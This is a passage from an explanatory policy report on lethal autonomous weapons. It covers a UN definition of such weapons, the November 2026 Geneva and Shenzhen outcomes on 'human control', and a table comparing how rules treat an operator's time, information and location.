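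The report also defines the weapons it covers. Its central test, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), is whether a system can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained before the adoption that the test depends on a system's capability, not the purpose of its design. A Patriot battery would therefore seem to qualify even while its crew is approving every shot, because it could fire without them. A drone seems to fall outside the definition if a pilot picks out a particular group of vehicles and the software only steers to them, but it falls inside if the software looks for any vehicle of a certain class.

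Aurel Sari, who wrote the EJIL: Talk! analysis, sees a further problem with networks. One sensor may detect a target, a computer elsewhere may confirm it, and the closest launcher may fire, so the combination that makes up the "weapon" can change from one attack to the next. Sari is mainly concerned with which parts need legal review. But a network also makes it hard to identify the human operating the system, since the people at the sensor, the computer and the launcher may each see a different part of the attack and assume someone else has judged the whole.

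### Geneva and Shenzhen in November

Brazil, Austria and five other countries wanted the convention's members to begin negotiating binding rules at their review conference in Geneva. On 21 November the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). They did not commit to making it binding. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, while the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement".

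The decision gives the experts a task and a deadline, but it puts no new duty on anyone who uses a weapon before then. It also keeps the consensus rule, so a single country can block an agreement. Countries that prefer the loosest reading of "control and human judgment" can therefore wait, which gives that reading a good chance of lasting.

Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed military AI in Shenzhen that month. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders want humans always involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that agreement. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is close to the phrase American diplomats had rejected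 in Geneva eight months earlier.

Neither statement identifies a decision, a weapon or a person. An officer who approves a search area in the morning counts as "involved" in whatever a drone attacks there hours later. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, a narrower and much clearer commitment because an outsider could at least tell what would break it.

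### Time, information and place

To supervise a machine, a person needs enough time, the right information and a position from which to perceive the fault. The rules cover these needs very unevenly:

| Text | Time for the human | Information for the human | Location of the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No minimum | An interface that trained operators can understand, with feedback on the system's status | Not specified |
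| UN experts' text, 2026 | No minimum | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects | Not specified |
| US and Chinese statements, November 2026 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposed law | Five seconds, with exceptions | Known failure modes and suitable uses, documented before purchase | No proposal |

The directive's exemption for defending crewed bases and ships refers to the location of the people under attack. The operator could in principle be elsewhere.

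The lack of a provision on the operator's location is probably the least serious gap, since air defence crews depend on a display to identify a target wherever they sit. A minimum decision time is useful when the situation allows it, but the people behind the Uruzgan and Kabul attacks had hours. The provisions on information matter more, but they mostly concern how well people understand the weapon. None of them requires an independent source for checking the weapon's picture of a particular target. The Patriot crews that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 lacked such a source.
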